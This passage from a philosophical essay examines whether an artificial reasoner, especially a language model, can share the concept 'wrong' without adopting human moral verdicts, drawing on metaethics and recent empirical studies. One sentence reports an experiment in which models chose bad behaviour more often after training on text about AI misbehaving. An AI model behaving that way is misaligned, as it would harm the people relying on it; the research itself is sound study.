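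Three commonplaces are far too few. X could be *disappointing to somebody*, Y *likely to be resented* and Z *eager to please*. Breaking a promise for convenience disappoints somebody, a person who knowingly disappoints others is likely to be resented, and a person eager to please is inclined not to disappoint anyone. All three statements are roughly true, but none is about morality any more. Jackson would add many more commonplaces to exclude such substitutes. But Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, questions the assumption that exactly one set of properties will fit. If folk morality's claims are weak enough to guarantee that some set fits, several sets may fit.

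This creates a trade-off for premise 4. A reasoner that accepts only a few commonplaces takes on little human morality, but its word "wrong" might equally well mean *disappointing*. Each further commonplace makes the meaning more definite but also commits the reasoner to more human opinion.

Jackson appeals to *mature* folk morality rather than today's, because people now hold conflicting moral opinions and revise them. Mature folk morality is the network of moral beliefs that would result from enough debate and critical reflection. A belief that most people now accept might not survive that process. Someone who shares the concept *wrong* is therefore committed to a body of moral belief that nobody has yet written down.

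### If anything is wrong

Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, criticize Cuneo and Shafer-Landau by comparing them with a Christian who thinks it a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence. Perhaps a faith that left this out would not be Christianity. But the concept of God can't guarantee that God exists, and if he doesn't exist, he doesn't reward benevolence. At most, the concepts could guarantee that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence.

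Evers and Streumer treat the fixed points in the same way. They say the conceptual truth is at most that *if anything is wrong*, it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation. They argue that "unmarried men are bachelors" needs no such condition, because *bachelor* and *unmarried man* are the same concept, so being an unmarried man is enough to be a bachelor. For recreational slaughter to be wrong, however, there must also be such a thing as wrongness.

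Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could deny this last step and hold that once the slaughter takes place, nothing else in the world is required for it to be wrong. Evers and Streumer reply that this would equally help anyone with a rival concept, including an "anti-moralist" who condemns people for preventing the slaughter.

The conditional reading allows for the *error theorist*, who holds that moral claims attribute properties that nothing has, so no act is wrong. An error theorist can accept every conditional while rejecting every fixed point. But the difference matters less for a second witness than it might seem, because once a reasoner calls even one act wrong, the conditional commits it to condemning recreational slaughter as well. It can avoid this only by holding that nothing is wrong, and then we would learn nothing about pigs in particular from its verdict on eating them.

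Error theorists also argue that the fixed points are not conceptual truths. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, points out that error theorists agree with philosophers like Cuneo and Shafer-Landau about what moral words mean, but disagree about whether anything in the world fits those words. It therefore makes little sense to accuse error theorists of lacking or misunderstanding the concept *wrong*. The remaining charge is that they miss what their own concept implies, which Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think happens because they let controversial theories overrule something far more evident. Ingram replies that philosophers do this all the time, for example when they conclude that time is unreal or that nobody has free will. An error theorist typically begins with ordinary moral intuitions, looks for a theory that would vindicate them, tries to repair it when it fails, and gives up the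 intuitions only when no repair works. This is a normal philosophical method, though its conclusion may be false.

Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, defends the fixed points by distinguishing between using a moral concept and theorising about it. He argues that error theorists, like anyone else, recoil from torturing children for fun and use the word "wrong" competently in daily life. They go astray only when they theorise about it, perhaps because they care too much about keeping their list of what exists short. He calls this a *meta-conceptual* deficiency and suggests that intellectual vices such as narrow-mindedness may cause it. He also criticises Ingram for offering no other explanation of the four marks. Evers and Streumer offer one. They argue that an error theorist can agree that a fixed point would be necessary and knowable a priori if it were true,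 and can attribute the bewilderment to how hard the error theory is to accept emotionally.

In *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, Ingram answers that people who accuse error theorists of intellectual vice need evidence they are unlikely to find. This seems fair, since there are narrow-minded people on both sides of most philosophical disputes, and a person's character is a poor guide to what their concepts imply.

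Kyriacou grants that someone can have the concept *wrong*, use it well, and sincerely reject the fixed points. Premise 4 might have needed this to be impossible. But such a person can't easily lose the tendency to see particular acts of cruelty as wrong. An artificial reasoner might likewise sort particular acts as we do but, when asked about its general view, answer that nothing is wrong. Humans who consulted it would then have to decide whether its testimony was the sorting or the general answer.

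### Someone who doubts that every vixen is a vixen

Timothy Williamson has a more general argument, which doesn't depend on doubts about the existence of wrongness. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) he argues that understanding a sentence never requires accepting it, even one as plainly true as "every vixen is a female fox". The teaching handout *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) explains that a man could come to believe that some immature male foxes are vixens too. Other people would say that he thinks some vixens are male, and they would be reporting a strange belief about vixens, in their own sense of the word.

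Williamson makes the same case for "every vixen is a vixen". He imagines Peter, who thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. Peter also believes a conspiracy theory on which foxes don't exist, so he doesn't accept that every vixen is a vixen. He may have published articles about the logic of "every", and he means the word in its ordinary English sense. Peter is wrong about both logic and foxes, but he is still a competent speaker of English.

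A real example is the logician Vann McGee, who argued that the rule "If A then B; A; therefore B" has exceptions. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, since Carter was much closer to winning. Most logicians disagree with McGee, but it would be ridiculous to say he doesn't understand "if".

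Suppose a woman believes that acts are wrong only because God forbids them, and an eccentric reading of scripture has persuaded her that God allows killing for sport. She condemns lying, theft and every other kind of murder, and feels guilty when she breaks a promise. Her view about killing for sport is appalling, but it is still a view about whether such killing is *wrong*, and her neighbours would be right to argue with her about it instead of teaching her what the word means.

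Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could accept most of this, since they allow that people who have a concept may deny what it implies. Williamson's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that people can know the fixed points simply by understanding them. As the handout presents his challenge, if "understanding" means only what every competent speaker has, Peter has it too, and it doesn't give him the knowledge. If it means everything a particular person brings to the sentence, it includes skill in reasoning, so the knowledge comes from more than the concept. In the moral case, what a person brings would include moral judgment. A reasoner might therefore acquire the concept *wrong* from humans and still need moral judgment of its own to see even that killing for sport is wrong.

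Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, agrees that no single sentence can test understanding, but thinks Williamson goes too far in denying any connection between understanding and belief. She points out that each of his characters has a reason for their unusual denial. Peter has his theory of "every" and believes in a conspiracy, and everything else he says about foxes is normal. If someone denied that vixens are female foxes and gave no reason, we would doubt that they knew the word.

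Wikforss borrows an example from Tyler Burge, in which a man reports that he drinks orangutans for breakfast. He might work at a zoo and have peculiar habits, or a quack might have sold him "orangutan juice". Without an explanation like these, the best interpretation is that he means orange juice. On her account, a speaker doesn't need any particular belief about orangutans, but their beliefs as a whole must be reasonable enough to count as beliefs about orangutans. Many different sets of beliefs can meet this requirement.

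This is close to the version of charity that makes speakers as rational as possible, and it is a more plausible account of which beliefs come with the concept *wrong* than a list of required beliefs. The woman who defends killing for sport keeps the concept because she agrees with her neighbours about so much else. If she also approved of lying, theft and broken promises, and could not explain why, they would have reason to think she meant something else by the word.

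### Concepts and conceptions

People who share a moral concept can still disagree deeply about what falls under it. In 1956 W. B. Gallie used the term *essentially contested concepts* for concepts such as *democracy* and *work of art*, whose proper use people argue about endlessly, with respectable reasons on each side. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished the *concept* of justice from rival *conceptions* of it. People with different conceptions can agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

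Ronald Dworkin used the distinction between a concept and a conception to explain what people ask for when they use a moral word. Suppose a father tells his children to treat others fairly. He has some examples in mind, which reflect his conception of fairness, but he is asking them to apply the concept, even if some of those examples turn out to be unfair. If a child later convinces him that something he used to do was unfair, he can accept that doing it always went against his instruction.

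Someone who asks whether eating animals is wrong is in the father's position. Their conception of wrongness probably includes an opinion about meat, but they aren't asking whether eating meat fits that conception. A reasoner can share their concept of wrongness, reject their conception of it, and give an answer they didn't expect. If premise 4 means only that the reasoner adopts the concept, it need not also adopt human opinions about meat.

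However, the distinction between a concept and a conception doesn't settle which moral beliefs belong to the concept. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would include the belief that recreational slaughter is wrong. Williamson would say that a competent speaker could reject even that. Jackson defines the concept by mature folk morality, which is what ordinary moral beliefs would become after debate, so two conceptions can compete only until that debate is over.

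### How much a reasoner inherits

Suppose people ask a reasoner 20 yes-or-no questions, each about whether a certain kind of act is wrong. If the concept of wrongness settled none of them, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. If it settles 8, 12 stay open and 2¹² = 4,096 sets remain. The reasoner has inherited a good deal, since the concept rules out all but one in every 256 sets, but it can still answer any of the 12 open questions either way.

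The other accounts allow more sets of answers. On Evers and Streumer's conditional reading, the reasoner may also hold that nothing is wrong, which adds one set, for a total of 4,097 (assuming that at least one of the 8 settled answers is "wrong"). On a view like Wikforss's, no single answer is compulsory. If the reasoner could reject up to two of the 8 without losing the concept, there would be 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 acceptable ways of answering them, and 37 × 4,096 = 151,552 sets in all.

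But consistency limits which answers a reasoner can combine. A reasoner that condemns eating pigs will find it hard to approve of eating cows. If the 12 open questions formed six pairs, and both questions in each pair required the same answer, only 2⁶ = 64 sets of answers would remain. The reasoner could still either condemn eating meat or permit it.

The count matters less than whether the 8 include the questions people want help with. They usually don't seem to, judging by what bewilders competent speakers. Someone who asks what could be wrong with killing people for fun bewilders them, but people on both sides of the argument about eating meat understand what the other side is claiming. The same is true of abortion, euthanasia and how much the rich owe the poor. If the concept openly settled one of these questions, competent speakers would not still be arguing about it.

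A moral concept might settle a disputed moral question without anyone noticing, because conceptual truths needn't be obvious. Perhaps the concepts *wrong*, *pain* and *animal* together imply that factory farming is wrong, and nobody has yet found the proof. That would be no reason to discount an artificial reasoner's verdict. Mathematicians share the concept *prime number*, and one of them can still discover a theorem that the others doubted. If a reasoner found the moral proof, human opinion about farming would not have settled its verdict, and verdict independence requires only that.

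Worse, people might mistake a shared prejudice for a conceptual truth. In a society where everyone had always eaten meat without question, the claim that eating a pig is wrong might cause as much bewilderment as a defence of recreational slaughter. People might conclude that a reasoner that made the claim didn't understand "wrong", and so dismiss its verdict on a question where they needed an independent view. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau doubt that evolution has distorted our sense of what is conceptually true, since such judgments are abstract and depend on general powers of reasoning that are reliable elsewhere. But custom and self-interest can also make a claim sound absurd. Bewilderment is therefore weak evidence of a conceptual mistake when the question is whether everyone is biased.

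Even if many moral beliefs were fixed points, a reasoner that held them could still be independent in general. Kyriacou argues that if there are moral fixed points, there are also epistemic ones, such as that knowledge requires truth and that believing something out of wishful thinking is irrational. Anna and Beth could share all of these and still answer the logic exam independently. Similarly, two reasoners can both hold that slaughtering people for fun is wrong and still reach their verdicts about pigs independently.

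Jackson's view leaves much less room for independent verdicts. If a reasoner inherits the whole network, and mature folk morality answers all 20 questions, the meaning of "wrong" already determines the only correct set of answers. The reasoner could still be useful, because nobody knows what mature folk morality will contain. It would be like a second accountant adding up the same ledger. If the two work separately, their agreement is good evidence that the sum is right, but neither can discover from the sum that an entry is false. If human morality still permitted eating pigs after all the debate and reflection Jackson asks for, a reasoner that called eating them wrong would be mistaken by definition, however good its reasons were.

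## Whether a language model can learn moral words without human verdicts

A moral concept leaves many questions open, so a reasoner could learn the concept of wrongness from humans and still reach its own verdict on whether eating pigs is wrong. Whether a language model can do this depends on what else it learns along with the word.

### How text teaches the word

A model learns "wrong" by predicting words in text that people have written. To predict the last word of "He read her diary while she was out, though he knew it was wrong," a model has to know how "wrong" fits into a sentence, and it helps to know that people object to reading other people's diaries. The training program makes a single adjustment that improves both kinds of knowledge. Over billions of sentences, the model learns from the same evidence how people use the word and what they apply it to.

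People can use the word "wrong" without condemning any particular act. "If it was wrong, you should apologise" connects wrongness with apology, and "She felt guilty because she knew it was wrong" connects it with guilt. A model could learn a good deal about the word from sentences like these without learning a verdict on any act.

Writers also disagree. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "Eating pigs is", of which 300 continue with "wrong" and 700 with "fine". A model that predicts well will give "wrong" a probability of about 0.3. That is the share of these sentences that continue with "wrong", not the probability that eating pigs is wrong. The model also learns what different writers say, so if the sentence begins "As the vegan pamphlet explained, eating pigs is", it will give "wrong" a probability close to 1.

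After this first stage of training, the model has taken in thousands of human verdicts on eating meat without settling on one. Developers then train it on conversations and feedback, after which it usually gives one kind of answer. That answer might summarize what people think, or it might depend on the arguments they gave, as a juror's verdict depends on the arguments from both sides. Knowing either the opinions or the arguments helps a model predict text, so we can't tell from the training method alone which of these the answer reflects.

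### Words that descend from ours

All this assumes that "wrong" in a model's output means *wrong*. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an argument that could support the assumption. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which mistakenly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it. His message is false because Peano didn't, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantive thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But if ants wandering across sand happened to trace the same sentence, it would not be about anyone.

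Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. This illustrates *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the view famous in the 1970s. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false about beeches. A language model's training text also consists of words with histories. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these histories may be enough to make the model's words refer, although it has never seen a tree. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer, which in their view depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community.

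If "wrong" works like "Peano", a reasoner can, contrary to Davidson's principle of charity, share the human concept while agreeing with humans about almost nothing. Premise 4 would then be nearly harmless, because a model could take the concept from us without accepting any of our verdicts. But nobody would consult Luke about Peano. A model is useful as a second witness only if it has at least a slight tendency to be right, and inheriting the word "wrong" doesn't give it one.

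However, "wrong" may not work like "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are names and words for things such as water, apples and elms. Each word's history began with people dealing directly with the thing it refers to, such as a man, a liquid or a tree. Philosophers disagree about whether the history of "wrong" began with anything comparable, and error theorists think it didn't.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a case closer to morality. A program called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. SmartCredit's programmers had trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. Lucie asks what makes "550" a measure of how creditworthy she is. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the program's causal history. They propose that a system can refer to the main causal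 source of a set of information it received in training.

SmartCredit's information about creditworthiness had passed through the assessors, so its scores might measure either how creditworthy people are or what an assessor would have said about them. The same doubt arises about a language model's "wrong". If human disapproval was the main cause of the sentences it learned from, its word might mean *disapproved of by people*. Its answer about pigs would then be a claim about what people disapprove of. Children also learn "wrong" from disapproving adults, yet nobody concludes that a child's word means *disapproved of by adults*. One reason is that a child can go on to say that the adults are wrong. Language models can write that sentence too, but the text they learned from contains many examples of it.

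### Whether history is enough

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but deny that a word's history is enough. They cite Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow the reference of a name, a speaker has to intend to use it as other people do. The intention needn't be conscious or easy to put into words, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model can't have even this kind of intention, because its training deals only with statistical relations between *tokens*, the pieces that software cuts text into.

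Their main evidence is ambiguity. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention settles which. A model stores "bat" under the same number in both cases, so they conclude that nothing in the model settles which is meant. "Wrong" is also ambiguous. It expresses a moral judgment when applied to lies and betrayals, but not when applied to keys, answers or telephone numbers.

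This is a fair description of the first step in a model's processing, but not of the later ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adjusts the numbers that represent a word based on the words before it. By the last layer, "wrong" in a sentence about a lie and "wrong" in a sentence about a key have different representations. That difference isn't yet an intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that it reflects only which words tend to occur together. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the required intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without knowing what a speech community is. They leave open whether language models have such an intention.

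Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply their own meaning for what language models produce, an *ersatz* meaning, and can often gain knowledge that way. A thermometer doesn't mean anything by its reading either, but the reading is good evidence because it varies with the temperature. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a language model's output would likewise have to be treated as evidence rather than testimony. People who wanted to use it to check human morality would have to ask whether it varies with what is really wrong, or only with what humans have written.

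In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever consider the opposite possibility, that a system's outputs mean something, but not what we take them to mean. Even when the system writes in English, its words could have different meanings from ours. A language model would then be like the vek reasoner, except that it would write "wrong" instead of "vek", so nobody would think to look for a translation. The principle of charity counts against this as long as the model applies "wrong" to the same acts as we do, and several recent studies have measured whether it does.

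### What is there before the feedback

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) provides evidence that models acquire many of their human verdicts before the feedback stage. Leaving that stage out may therefore not give developers a more independent reasoner. The paper studied four *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. All were released in 2024, and they were Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B.

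Their method asks a model to label a set of claims as true or false, without showing it any human labels. One claim is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." The method, called Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with random labels on a few claims and then searches for the set of labels that makes this sum as high as possible:

Σᵢ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled claims)

Here *yᵢ* is the label on claim *xᵢ*, and P is the probability the base model assigns to that label given the other labelled claims. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. The search also penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

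The researchers then compared the labels with human ones. On 2,024 everyday judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, all four models matched the human label at least 81% of the time. They did better than the chat versions of the same models, which had been through the later training. On everyday cases from another collection, ETHICS, the Mistral base model scored 67% when asked directly and 96% with the search. Mistral gained less, from 49% to 60%, when it had to choose the more pleasant of two experiences.

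The title describes this elicitation as "unsupervised", but only the labelling was. The models had already trained on text containing an enormous number of human moral verdicts, and the search finds the set of labels that this training makes most predictable. The experiment therefore suggests that models learn the verdicts from the text, and that leaving out the feedback would not remove them. It doesn't show that a model can have the concept without the verdicts.

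A further test used 8,094 statements that combined rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. All the models denied rights to fewer groups when a statement said that people *should* have a right than when it said that they have it. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that models have learned human aspirations as well as human prejudices. If so, a model that criticises human practice may still be repeating what it learned from humans.

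The scoring also makes it impossible to find an independent verdict, because any label that differs from the human one counts as a mistake, even if it reflects something the human raters missed. Most research has the same limitation. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and finds that 52 score verdicts against a reference standard. It adds that newer models may have seen widely available tests during training, which would make agreement even less informative. ETHICS also excludes ambiguous cases on which its raters disagreed, so a high score doesn't show how a model would answer a question that divides people, such as whether to eat meat.

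### Moral concerns inside the model

Another way to separate concepts from verdicts is to look at a model's internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models, seven of them base models and seven the same models after further training. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these they assembled about 200 short scenarios and recorded the numbers inside the model as it reached the last token of each one. They then averaged the recordings for one foundation, say loyalty, and subtracted the average for the comparison scenarios:

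**v** = mean(loyalty scenarios) − mean(comparison scenarios)

The result, **v**, is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. If the model detects that a text is about loyalty, its state should lie further along this direction. The team checked this on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In every base model, all five directions separated the labelled posts from a comparison group, though sometimes only slightly. For some directions, a labelled post may have scored higher than a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Further training strengthened some directions, such as the one for care in Llama-3.1-8B, and weakened others, including all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

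These directions mark the kind of moral concern a text raises rather than whether an act is right or wrong. Betrayal and cruelty lie along different directions, even though people condemn both. This is about as close as the recent studies come to finding a moral concept separate from a verdict.

The team's next experiment makes the separation less clear. They used a technique called *steering*, adding a direction to the model's internal state while it filled in a questionnaire about moral values. Adding the loyalty direction made the model endorse loyalty more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. So the direction that represents whether a case is about loyalty also influences how much loyalty matters to the answer.

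But the same result can encourage someone who wants an independent reasoner. Under moderate steering, the models kept their general abilities while their moral priorities changed, so a model's priorities could apparently move far from ours without the model losing the ability to use moral words. In this experiment, however, the researchers chose the new priorities. The directions also came from scenarios people had sorted into human categories, so the method could not find a moral category that only the model uses.

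### The same verdict for different reasons

Verdicts might agree even though the concepts behind them differ. In the translator's table, *wasteful* matched "vek" on nearly every act, and a model might likewise apply "wrong" to the same acts we do but on the basis of some other property. One way to check is to ask the model for its reasons.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short cases from ETHICS to seven language models and to people, with three people judging each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority between 88% and 89% of the time, about as often as two of the human judges agreed with each other. In three of the five areas, the people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

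In one case someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected this excuse, but most of the people marked it as irrelevant to paying the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 38%, while the three commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people named a principle in these cases, they most often named keeping promises, which the models mentioned far less.

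The models seem to have based their answers on the theft, not on whether the driver had a good excuse for not paying. A person who did the same would reach the right answer here for a poor reason, and would probably go wrong if the driver had instead said, "No, I have a pass, and by the way I stole this car." The theft would still be wrong, but the pass would be a good excuse for not paying cash.

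For cases of everyday wrongdoing, the researchers measured how much two judges' reasons overlapped by dividing the number of reasons both gave by the number either gave. The average was 0.42 for two people, 0.35 for a person and a model, and 0.69 for two commercial models. Models' reasons therefore differed from people's only somewhat more than people's differed from one another's. The commercial models' reasons were much more alike, so someone who asks three models about eating animals and gets the same answer with the same reasons learns little more than they would from asking one.

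The models and the human judges also had real disagreements about verdicts. In one case, someone who has sold a customer a good truck claims to deserve praise from him that will bring in more business. The three people who judged this claim found it reasonable, but the three commercial models did not. This looks like ordinary disagreement about what people deserve, since both sides clearly understand the claim. The models also don't seem to have copied their verdict from these judges, though they may have copied it from somebody else. Machidon and colleagues point out that their five judges shared a broadly Central European background, so another group might have sided with the models.

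The reasons models give may not be what produced their verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They used other language models to sort the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Some models gave lofty reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better. The models that did the sorting may have overrated lofty language. Still, if models pick up a style of moral argument this readily, asking for their reasons is a weak test of which concept they use.

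None of these studies varied what the models had read. Testing whether a model can learn moral words without human verdicts would require training one on text that excludes those verdicts.

### A test that withholds the answers

In 2017 Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a similar test for consciousness. It asks a machine about ideas that come easily to beings with an inner life, such as whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program or swap bodies with somebody else. In the most demanding version, the testers wait to see whether the machine comes up with such ideas by itself. A machine that has read human books could answer by imitating them, so the testers must first cut it off from the internet and from what people have written about consciousness.

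David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel criticised the test in 2021, and their criticism leads to a familiar dilemma. A machine that has learned nothing about consciousness may not understand the questions, but one that has learned enough to understand them may have learned how people answer. They also describe an "audience problem". The people the test is meant for suspect that a machine could behave just like us and feel nothing, so they have the same reason to doubt a machine that passes.

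The audience problem also arises for morality. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model's outputs mean nothing because of how the model works internally. A model that had never read a moral verdict but began to write "wrong" beside descriptions of torture would work the same way, so its outputs should not change their minds.

The dilemma about withholding text also applies here, but the developers would first have to decide what to withhold. Removing every sentence that contains "wrong", "ought" or "immoral" would still leave "He stole her savings" and "The victims never got their money back", from which a reader can easily tell what the writer thinks. To keep human verdicts out, the developers would also have to remove the many descriptive words that imply a moral judgment.

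Removing human verdicts from the training text would probably mean removing "steal". A thief takes something that belongs to someone else without permission, and both "belongs" and "permission" are about what people may and may not do. With those words removed as well, the model could still read that a man picked up a purse and left with it, but it could not tell whether he was a thief or the purse's owner.

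Some uses of "victim" might survive a filter for moral verdicts, since people speak of earthquake victims without blaming the earthquake. But calling someone a victim of fraud says that somebody wronged them. A filter that looked only for the word would treat both uses alike.

"Promise" is the hardest of the three. The model could learn that people who say "I promise to come" usually come, and that others are angry if they don't. But buses also usually come when the timetable says they will, and people are angry if they don't. A promise differs from a timetable because it obliges the person who makes it to keep it, and a text that conveys this obligation also conveys a moral belief. Without such texts, the model could learn "promise" only as a word for a kind of forecast.

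Filtering would also remove a lot of text. Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a morally loaded word, and a typical document has 300 sentences. The chance that a document contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Removing every document with a loaded word would therefore discard about 95% of the collection, including nearly all novels, newspapers and court reports. Removing only the sentences with loaded words would keep more, but a reader can often guess what a missing sentence said from the ones around it.

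Removing the vocabulary also does not always remove the subject. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, studied 115 models, some of which developers had apparently trained to deny having experiences. When asked to choose a topic for creative writing, the models most prone to denial often chose themes like erasure and archives of possibilities. DeTure interprets these themes as consciousness under other names, which is generous because they are common in fiction. The models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about consciousness, so the study shows at most that training can suppress the words while leaving the ideas in place.

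A model trained only on text that passed the complete filter would be a kind of vek reasoner. Before humans could ask it whether eating pigs is wrong, they would have to teach it the word "wrong" with definitions and examples, and the examples would be human verdicts.

The filter can be lighter for morality than for consciousness, however. The test for consciousness is meant to show whether a machine arrives at certain ideas without help, so any help spoils the result. Someone who wants a second opinion about eating meat doesn't care whether the model arrived at the concept *wrong* without help. Its training text can include claims that lying and causing pain for no reason are wrong, as long as it includes nothing about whether eating animals is wrong. If the model then answers that eating pigs is wrong, human opinion on that question hasn't settled its answer, so the model has verdict independence.

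Even this would be difficult to do well. Cookery books never argue that eating pork is permissible, but a model could infer from their many pork recipes that most people think it is. The developers would have to remove the recipes, and probably also hunting stories, farming manuals and most menus. When they later asked the model for its verdict, they could tell it that people kill pigs and eat them.

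### Filtered and dated models

Developers have begun to filter training text for other purposes. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents that could help someone make biological weapons and trained models of about seven billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and it was hard to teach them later, while their other abilities seemed unaffected. Withholding a subject can therefore work, but biological weapons are a narrow subject that rarely comes up in novels or recipes. The models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a question, which is encouraging for a filter that requires facts about pigs to be supplied later.

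In an experiment published in January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues varied how much of their models' training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. In tests, the models chose bad behaviour more often after training on more text about bad behaviour, and less often after training on more text about good behaviour. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether a model can judge an act wrong when its training text contained no verdict on acts of that kind.

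Other researchers limit the text by date. In December 2025, a group from Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of models each trained only on text written before a certain year. The earliest cut-off is 1913. The aim is to let historians question a model that has no information about later events. The group warns that the models reproduce the racism and misogyny of their sources, as one would expect if a model takes its verdicts from its text. Text limited by date still contains human verdicts, though from the past rather than the present. People argued about eating meat, for example, long before 1913.

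But a model of this kind could be useful for questions that nobody had asked when its training text was written. A writer in 1913 had no opinion on whether it is wrong to post a friend's photograph on the internet without asking. A model trained only on text from that time would have learned the words "wrong", "friend" and "privacy", and someone could explain the internet to it. Its answer would show to what extent a reasoner can use moral words to answer a question when it has no verdict to copy. The attitudes of 1913 would still influence the answer but could not directly determine it.

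None of these experiments tests moral verdicts in this way, and no published experiment seems to. It is therefore untested whether a language model can learn the word "wrong" without also adopting human verdicts on disputed questions.

### What one developer says its words mean

Developers can also say what they want a model to mean by moral words. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the character and values it hopes they will have. In it, Anthropic says that words such as "good" and "ethical" mean whatever they ordinarily mean, and leaves open whether that is an objective truth, a human consensus or something less tidy.

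Anthropic's stated position doesn't settle what Claude's words mean, any more than SmartCredit's programmers could settle what "550" means by announcing it. But it does bear on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that a borrowed word keeps its meaning only if the borrower intends to use it as others do. Anthropic clearly has that intention, and it uses the document in training, so Claude will probably say that it has the intention too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that Claude's statement is one more prediction about tokens.

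The constitution also sets out both things that people want from a second witness. It expresses the hope that where Claude comes to see further than humans on ethical questions, it will use argument to help them see further too. But it also says that if a conclusion seriously conflicts with values most humans share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation, Claude should take that as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Condemning the slaughter of pigs does not conflict with any of these values. However, if one of the shared values were a bias of the whole species, a model that followed this instruction would always have a reason to doubt any argument that exposed the bias.

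## Sharing only thin concepts, identified by their role in action

A language model's "wrong" may get its meaning from the people whose writing the model learned from. The vek reasoner learned from nobody, so something else would have to make "vek" mean *wrong*, perhaps what the reasoner does with its verdicts. People who judge an act wrong normally decide against doing it, and they blame others who do it without an excuse. This is the concept's *normative role*. On the first proposed middle way, any thinker whose word has this role has the concept, whatever acts the thinker applies the word to. The reasoner would then share a single thin concept with humans, so it could reject every moral opinion we hold and still answer our question about eating animals.

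### The missionary and the twin planet

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. His grammar book translates one of their words as "good", and the islanders do use it as their most general term of praise. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle. This surprises the islanders, who reserve it for bold, burly people with plenty of scalps, but they understand that he is praising the meek. They think the meek don't deserve it. If "good" were a descriptive word like "red", such a large difference in use would suggest a mistranslation. Hare thought the translation was right, because the missionary and the islanders both use the word to commend.

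Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons told a similar story in the early 1990s to criticise Richard Boyd's theory, which holds that a moral word stands for whatever property causally regulates its use. They modelled the story on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call this liquid "water", but when they say "Water isn't H2O", they aren't contradicting anyone on Earth, because their word stands for XYZ.

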